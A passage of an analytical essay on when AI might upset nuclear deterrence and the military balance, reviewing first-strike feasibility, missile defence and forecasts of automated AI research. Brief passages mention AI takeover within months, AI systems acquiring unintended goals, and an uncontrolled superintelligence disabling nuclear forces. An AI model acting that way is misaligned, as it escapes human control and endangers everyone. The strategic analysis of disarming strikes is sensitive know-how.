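years of normal progress. A century of progress in a decade makes *k* equal to 10. A one-year lead is then worth ten years of technology, and a gap like the one in 1991 takes a lead of two or three years. Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of mere months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI. At ten times the normal pace, seven months is worth less than six years of weapons progress. To make it worth 20, research would have to run about 34 times as fast as normal.

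Besides Iraq's isolation, which Gubrud pointed out in 1997, the comparison has two weaknesses. The coalition's trained units already had its better weapons, whereas a lead in AI would at first produce only designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war is evidence only about the conventional balance.

Aschenbrenner therefore argues separately that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrents. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces inside enemy territory, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. He cites Iran's recent attack on Israel as an example of effective defence, since defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles. That was a remarkable result against conventional warheads, but the same interception rate would let through about three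 of 300 nuclear missiles.

### The conditions for a strategic monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most contests while their nuclear deterrents still worked. It might come from a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, or from a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the mercy of one state, which amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

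They regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and compare the only state to have it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But several of the weapons on their list, such as a system that can find submarines anywhere in the ocean or one that locates every mobile launcher, might be within reach of AI that is excellent at one job. They define a strategic monopoly by its result, so the definition doesn't rule out achieving one with lesser AI.

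Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out what would have to be true for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage:

1. It must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability.
2. It must undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman argue that without the first condition, military power would grow gradually and rivals could build their own systems and keep up, because technology that develops gradually tends to spread across borders. Rivals would also see the advantage coming and could interfere in time. For the same reason, Katzke and Futerman choose superintelligence over AGI. A country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and the first country to develop AGI may not be the best at that.

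Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence and present these conditions as assumptions its supporters must make, so they have some reason to choose strict ones. The first condition looks stricter than necessary. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in March 2026, Winter-Levy says that how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts both matter. Against a slow defender, gradual progress may be enough. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. According to Pimpale, the Navy could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines by the 1980s. This advantage came without any sudden leap, though Winter-Levy says it was never large enough for a disarming first strike.

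Rivals would not always see a gradual lead coming, either. They would notice sensors spreading across an ocean or interceptors filling an orbit, but they might well miss a program that gets more out of satellite pictures and intercepted signals that the United States already collects. The first condition would be better stated as requiring the attacker to improve faster than the defender can notice and respond. Rapid AI progress is the most obvious way to meet it, but a slow bureaucracy on the defender's side would also help.

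The second condition is harder to meet. A state can defeat a second-strike force by destroying the weapons, stopping the order to fire them, or shooting down the missiles in flight.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos and airfields don't move, so the hardest parts of an arsenal to destroy are submarines and missiles carried on trucks. Submarines are the harder of the two. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy explains that they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where seawater blocks radar and only low-frequency sound travels far. Commercial shipping is making the background noisier while submarines get quieter, and nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide.

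AI could help find submerged submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and the slight wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes the equipment this would take. Radar satellites could look for wakes at night and through cloud. Satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Because satellites would catch only glimpses, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine after it was found.

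None of this obviously needs superintelligence. It needs software that is very good at picking signals out of noise and steering drones, and a huge number of sensors to supply the data. Some of those sensors would have to sit in contested waters, where the other side could remove or deceive them. The other side could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its real submarines close to home. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. His forecast accounts for moves and countermoves, but a superintelligence could overturn it by discovering a new way to sense submarines, if the physics allows one.

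Mobile launchers are a better match for ordinary AI. Satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than American analysts can study, and the launchers themselves appear in military parades, so there are plenty of pictures on which to train software. Speed matters as much as accuracy. A launcher that drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after the last sighting could be anywhere in a circle of area

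π(*vt*)²

A launcher that moves at 60 kilometres an hour and was last seen ten minutes ago could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres, though roads and terrain narrow the search. Halving the delay cuts that area to a quarter, but the defender can undo the gain by driving twice as fast. Most unclassified studies assume that the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so software that analyses images faster would save many warheads.

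Other defences are similarly cheap. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoys, hide launchers in tunnels, reduce its radio signals or, in a crisis, shoot at the satellites. Most of these measures don't require advanced AI. Here too, more intelligence has limited value without better data. Reasoning can't distinguish a decoy from a real launcher if the two look identical to every available sensor.

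A disarming strike also has to be almost perfect. If an attacker destroys each of *n* targets with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is *pⁿ*. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical country with ten submarines at sea and 100 launchers on the move.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 110 targets |
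|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 33 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

In practice the attempts would not be independent, because one successful trick could protect many launchers and one breakthrough could expose them all. But the table still suggests that superintelligence might matter most for reaching the last row. Narrower AI with enough sensors could plausibly take a state to the first row. Only the last row comes close to a disarming strike, and even there the attacker has a one in ten chance of missing at least one launcher, which could be a submarine with as many as 200 warheads.

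The attacker also has to believe the figures. Nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real targets, and Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system's report that it had found every Chinese weapon. A superintelligence's report might be correct long before any government was willing to risk its cities by acting on it.

How complete the strike has to be depends partly on politics. On the classic view of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy says US policy has long followed another view, damage limitation, on which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that holds this view could gain leverage from AI that finds most of a rival's weapons, well before anyone can find them all.

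### Disabling command systems

An attacker might try to stop the order to use nuclear weapons rather than destroy the weapons themselves. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. AI could make it easier to track mobile command posts and attack satellites, but better software would hardly affect other parts. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not destroy them.

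Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. An intruder could blind early-warning systems or stop orders from getting through. This would take extraordinary hacking skill, but AI could become superhuman at hacking without being better than people at nearly everything else. So AI capable of such an attack might arrive well before superintelligence.

It is much less clear that hacking alone could prevent retaliation. The attacker would need lasting, undetected access to some of the world's best-protected networks, and could test its tools only on models of those networks built from incomplete information. Nuclear states also keep separate networks, which run different software and in some cases may not be digital.

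States have prepared for the loss of their leaders as well. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to be gone. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes automated systems of this kind as one way for a state to ensure retaliation when a first strike might cripple its command network. Such systems are dangerous because they could fire by mistake, but they make cutting off the leadership less useful.

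A cyberattack would therefore mostly cause delay. A delay of half an hour could matter a great deal, but only if other forces were destroying submarines and launchers in the meantime.

### Missile defence

A good enough defence would protect an attacker whose first strike missed some of the enemy's missiles. Existing systems fall far short. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit. If the shots are independent, it takes six of them to stop one missile with 99 percent confidence, because 0.45⁶ is about 0.008. The 44 interceptors are then enough for about seven missiles, or fewer if the missiles release decoys, while China has hundreds of missiles. Winter-Levy says Washington has talked of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

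In his 2026 article, Pimpale argues that AI could change the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the cost advantage. If AI automated enough design, integration and production work to cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender.

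But the example requires a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's cost, and elsewhere in the article he expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware tenfold. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, before accounting for misses and decoys.

Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious given his own evidence. He examines two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and production and launch 31 to 51 percent. If AI made everything except production and launch free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production and launch to become three to five times cheaper.

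Pimpale replies that much of what counts as production cost is payment for other people's intellectual work. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Defence contractors also pay extra for paperwork and security clearances. These are good reasons to expect interceptors to become much cheaper, but weaker reasons to expect their price to fall to a hundredth of what it is now.

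In his longer essay, he envisages around 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The AI he has in mind is "not necessarily superintelligent". It can do most programming and routine office work, and it helps human engineers finish projects faster. Factories and launch sites would still limit how quickly a country could deploy such a system. A state facing a perfect missile shield could also try other means of delivery, such as smuggled bombs or Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

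### A surprise attack in peacetime

Pimpale thinks that a disarming strike would be most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, because most of the target country's weapons would then be in known places. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea, and hit everything else before the other side's leaders could respond. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while he estimates that leaders would need at least 15 to assess a warning and order retaliation. Missile defence would have to intercept any missiles that survived the strike. He estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could develop this capability in two to five years.

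This is the most serious challenge to the case for superintelligence, since it relies mostly on speed and mass production rather than exceptional intelligence. But the plan needs both secrecy and enormous scale. A rival that saw 100,000 objects going into orbit could keep more submarines at sea and its launchers dispersed, which would make the attack much harder. Pimpale suggests that the attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as space data centres. That might work for a while, but the disguise would have to fool intelligence services for years when they had good reason to be suspicious.

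Pimpale's dates may also be too late. He places his scenario between 2032 and 2038, partly because he extrapolates from AI that could complete one-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability in 2026. METR's figure for Mythos, 3.1 hours, is already three times as long. If the AI he describes arrives in the late 2020s, most of the remaining delay will come from construction.

### Methods that nobody has thought of

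The known routes depend heavily on sensors, interceptors and the defender's habits. The argument that superintelligence in particular is needed rests more on methods nobody has imagined yet. Aschenbrenner mentions remotely deactivating every nuclear weapon, and Hendrycks and colleagues allow for "unknown unknowns" in their list.

Sceptics doubt that intelligence can do so much. The political scientist James Fearon thinks states could defeat the proposed methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Fearon wrote a chapter on the nuclear revolution for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Edward Geist of RAND argues that some of the problems may be computationally intractable, meaning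 no feasible amount of computing would solve them. He adds that AI could also help the defender to deceive.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can tell whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against ruling the possibility out, but the gorillas would have been equally unable to predict when their defeat would happen. A forecaster who relies on unknown methods has no basis for estimating the lag between superintelligence and the end of deterrence, except to say that it might be short if the method needed only software and longer if it required building something physical.

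### Small leads and large ones

All of this assumes that one side has superintelligence and the other does not. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether any single level of AI would be decisive. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level *N*, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below, including a rival at level *N* − 1. But progress may be more continuous. A side at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 and still have no decisive advantage over one at level 29.

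If they are right, forecasters should predict when one state will get far enough ahead of the others, which might never happen, rather than when superintelligence will first exist. Catching up is often easier than leading, because a rival can train its models on the outputs of a better one or steal the better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five would withstand a determined attack by a major state. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to help the armed forces of the country that develops it, but thinks the advantages of being first are easy to overstate.

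Supporters of the superintelligence case reply that a small lead could widen very quickly once AI improves itself. Suppose the first level of improvement takes twelve months to reach, each later level takes half as long as the one before, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. After 18 months the leader has reached the second level and the rival the first. After 22½ months the leader has reached the fourth level and the rival is still on the first, so the lead has grown from one level to three in four and a half months.

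The reply is a good one about capability, but the lead in time has not grown. The rival reaches the fourth level at 28½ months, six months after the leader, unless the leader finds a way to stop it. If progress has slowed by then, the capability gap closes again. The leader would therefore have about six months to use its superior AI to disarm its opponent. That might be enough for a cyberattack, but it is much less than the two to five years Pimpale gives for building satellites and interceptors. Superintelligence might shorten the building work, but it would have to shorten it a great deal.

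Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for the sake of argument that rapid self-improvement is likely, but point out that it also makes AI harder to control. An AI system gives a state a decisive advantage only if the state still controls it. Katzke and Futerman see the same difficulty, because the sudden leap in their first condition would leave very little time to develop new methods of control. This is a strong reason to doubt that the winner of a race would rule the world, but a weaker reason to think that nuclear deterrence would survive, since an uncontrolled superintelligence might disable both sides' weapons and end deterrence without any state having won.

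### What superintelligence dates well and what it dates too late

Superintelligence is the best candidate milestone for forecasting the complete end of nuclear deterrence between great powers. Ending deterrence would require an attack that succeeds almost perfectly against several kinds of weapon at once, with no chance to practise and against an opponent trying to prevent it. Narrower AI could improve each part of the attack, but there is little evidence that it could make the whole attack reliable enough for a government to attempt. The forecast should also specify how far the leading state is ahead. "One state has superintelligence, and its nearest rival is at least two years behind" is much less likely than "superintelligence by 2033", but it is much more informative, because both Washington and Beijing could have superintelligence by the end of 2033.

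Superintelligence is probably too late a milestone for almost any military shift short of neutralizing nuclear deterrents. Subnuclear dominance leaves those deterrents in place by definition, so a state can achieve it without solving the hardest problem. The coalition in the Gulf War won with a technological lead and without superintelligence. The nuclear balance could also shift before superintelligence if AI let one state track most of another's launchers, or made a threat to limit damage believable.

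Suppose a forecaster expects that one country will gain the AI lead Pimpale describes in 2028, and that superintelligence will arrive in 2033. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike in peacetime would become possible two to five years after the lead is gained. That would be between 2030 and 2033, or zero to three years before superintelligence. He may well be too optimistic about the attacker's chances. But if he is right, a defence ministry that waited for superintelligence before sending more submarines to sea could be three years late.

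## The case for automated AI research

Some forecasters watch for the automation of AI research, a milestone that would come before superintelligence. They expect every broader milestone to arrive sooner once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. AGI and superintelligence might then follow within months, which would make automated research the last clear warning before them. The idea has reached the defence press, where *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

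### From coding to weapons

The argument is that AI would take over the programming in an AI laboratory, and later the judgement about which experiments to run and what the results mean, which forecasters call research taste. The laboratory would then improve its models faster. Those models would become good at much more than AI research, and engineers would use them to develop weapons, sensors and military software.

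The evidence is strongest for coding and gets weaker further along the chain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026, though the company adds that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The main evidence on research judgement and faster progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, summarises it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

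The last step in the argument is the weakest for a military forecast, because METR measured how fast AI models improve, and nobody can infer the speed of weapons development from that. The next weakest is the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, which critics of short timelines have focused on.

### *AI 2027* as a forecast

The best-known predicted dates for automated AI research come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge the scenario as a forecast.

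But readers often mistake the year in the title for the central estimate. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Their medians were later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only slightly before it. The story's details are even less likely than its timing. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI systems would acquire the particular goals they have in the story.

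In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario would go from automated coding in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029.

### The August 2026 method

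In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to date the Automated Coder. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is *u* now, has to reach *U*, and the excess doubles every *D* months, the wait is

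*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)) months

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2x now and 20x at the milestone, with the excess over 1x doubling every five months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would therefore arrive in about May 2028, counting from August 2026.

The inputs are partly guesses, and the project discussed several alternatives. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 4x in April 2026. They also gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. A METR study of programmers found an uplift as low as 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. The project's more complex model requires 32x instead of 20x. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

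| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |

The level needed at the end has little effect on the date, because growth is very fast by then. Today's uplift matters more, and companies and outside researchers disagree widely about it. Even the extreme case in the last row gives a date within four years, but only if the excess keeps doubling every five months.

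The Automated Coder doesn't complete the argument, because a company could automate all its programming and still wait for people to decide what to try next. The project's later work therefore focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

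The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

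METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration. But other causes probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A better kind of model can raise scores quickly even if people did all the research behind it.

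Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers, which is understandable. But the public evidence is now considerably better for an acceleration than for its cause.

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.) Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

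(1 + *s*) ÷ *s*

This is 3 if algorithms supplied half of past progress and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers and experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

research effort = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

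Without more computing power for experiments, getting two to three times the effort takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times the labour, because researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported about twelve times.

Ten times the labour in this sense means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is worth far more than ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this speedup serial labour acceleration. In that earlier post, Ryan Greenblatt judged even a fourfold acceleration at Anthropic very unlikely and wrote that believing in one would radically shorten his timelines.

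### The November 2026 revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. They therefore now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 percent chance before 2029. His inputs had put the much easier Automated Coder milestone in 2028.

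They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed gained from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
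| Run the project's full model and keep the runs that match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

The five dates agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. Most of them depend on Anthropic's internal figures or on METR's reading of them, so an error there would move several rows at once. The first four methods also ignore the further acceleration that automation would cause, so their dates could be too late.

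The February date deserves the least weight. In August, even in the fastest version of the full model, the chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November was less than 4 percent. Either the speedup is smaller than METR's figures suggest or the model was wrong. Keeping only the model's rare fast runs makes it match the new figure without explaining what went wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they have reached no strong conclusion about that. Requiring the runs to also match a speedup of 1.2x in May gives later dates.

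Not everyone was surprised by the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he had already made his large changes and made only small ones afterward. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Experiments and computing power

An old objection to short AI timelines is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. So even thousands of brilliant automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use the same data centre.

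Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop. Better AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort, which produces better AI. A shortage of chips would mean that extra labour adds less to total effort. Davidson thinks METR's result counts against the most extreme version of this objection, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The result does not test the more moderate view that chips will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to find them.

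METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, "far from inevitable". But he says automating research would make progress much faster even without one.

The most direct criticism of the revision comes from Karthik Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew less comfortable with them. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips. In a model of Greenblatt's, doubling the usual growth of experimental computing power speeds up overall progress by a factor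 of 1.24, even if the amount AI helps doesn't change.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff's own estimates. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. His figure fits a rule that working *k* times as fast is worth having *k*² times the staff, since one in 49 is about 2 percent. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, which implies working only about 1.3 times as fast. This figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, but it is still far below 12.

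According to Tadepalli, an uplift as small as OpenAI's answers imply would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12, though he thinks the true uplift was somewhat higher. Multiplying that by the 1.24 from extra experiments gives almost the 1.4 that METR estimates when it includes all developers' models. His two explanations could therefore account for almost all of the lowest of METR's main estimates, but they fall well short of 1.9.

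Chips also affect the gap between states. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself, but the theft would not supply the chips to run it. In Cotra's simple model, once AI does all the research, labour and experiments both depend on computing power, so a state with the same models as its rival and a quarter of the chips would have about a quarter of the research effort. A forecast of the military balance should therefore account for how many automated researchers each side can run, as well as who had the first one.

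### The METR pilot study

In August 2025, METR published a small study, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, on the expected effects of automated research. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had passed various tests of research ability by 2027, and said how they thought an acceleration would affect society.

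The study measured progress in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as the extra computing power that would have given the same improvement. The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 percent | 8 percent |
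| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5 percent | 18 percent |

The assumption about month-long projects removed most of the gap between these medians, because the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate while the experts hardly changed theirs. The experts may have already expected AI to succeed at such projects, or they may have thought they would learn little from its success. Both groups thought they would learn little from good results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027.

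A third condition was that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. If that happened, the expert forecasters considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some of the superforecasters were much more sceptical. The groups disagreed most about what this condition would imply, and it matters most here because it is the closest of the three to the Superhuman AI Researcher.

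The experts and superforecasters differed far more over the consequences. The study asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups raised their estimates in similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the experts' estimates remained far higher.

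The written rationales help explain the gap. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters disagreed about whether it implied AGI, and doubted that AGI would have such large effects because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to limit them.

METR calls the results only suggestive, and eighteen people are too few to represent either profession. The superforecasters' 8 percent also looks low now that METR has measured a pace at one company about twice the old one, and superforecasters did worst in Todd's comparison of recent AI forecasts. But that record concerns AI abilities, so it is little evidence about whether they are wrong to expect the physical world to change slowly. That slowness is the main reason to doubt that faster AI research would soon shift the conventional balance.

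### Better models are not yet weapons

AI research may be unusually easy to speed up because an automated researcher can change a program, run it and measure the result entirely on computers. A missile designer has to wait for parts and book a test range, and even then a test cannot show how a real opponent would respond.

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon takes ten years to develop, with half spent on design and analysis and half on building and testing. If AI makes design and analysis ten times as fast, that half takes six months and the whole project takes five and a half years. Development is then less than twice as fast, not counting any time for adoption. Even if design and analysis were instant, building and testing would still take five years.

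Tadepalli has doubts about the step from superhuman researchers to AI that is excellent at everything, and that step is even more doubtful for military uses. People with long timelines argue that AI needs data from each new field, and hardly any data exists on great-power war. METR's study contains no evidence against their argument.

One reply is that the cyber balance can shift with very little construction, so it might shift soon after automated research arrives, or even before. Another is that AI could also speed up building and testing, with better simulations and automated factories. That seems plausible, but it requires robots and machine tools as well as automated researchers, which adds another uncertain step.

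Supporters can also concede the point about weapons and keep the milestone. It would still be useful as an early warning, because a five-year lag between automated research and a new generation of weapons would give a rival time to prepare. The objection is much more serious for anyone who expects the conventional balance to shift in the same year that the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives.

### How clear the warning would be

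People disagree about how much time the warning would give. The November forecasts allow for a few months between the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Some people expect even less notice before a catastrophe. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If Tadepalli is right, there may be years between superhuman AI researchers and AI that matches experts in every field.

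It is also uncertain whether anyone would recognise the warning. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. According to Cotra, the company said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but disagreed about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

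These disagreements arose even though METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company, and a foreign government would have much less information. Mowshowitz observes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump in ability and otherwise unchanged progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included. An intelligence analyst in Beijing with only the public scores could reasonably have concluded in October 2026 that nothing unusual was happening. An analyst who suspected hidden progress could not have known how far it had gone, and might have advised preventive action against a laboratory that was still years from automating its research.

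## The case for human-level general AI

Military power draws on many more kinds of work than AI research does. People have to design weapons, negotiate contracts, schedule repairs, read intercepted messages, route fuel and write orders, and a shortage of any one skill can hold up the rest. Many defence analysts therefore condition their forecasts on AGI, an AI that is about as good as people at nearly everything. They expect it to do more for a state's armed forces than an AI that is brilliant in a single field.

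Some simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of a project and works *s* times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual pace. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

An AI that does a fifth of the work instantly makes a project only 1.25 times as fast, while one that does nine tenths of the work at three times human speed makes it 2.5 times as fast. This calculation fits a project that needs all its parts, such as building a submarine, better than it fits a break-in to a computer network, where one skill may be enough.

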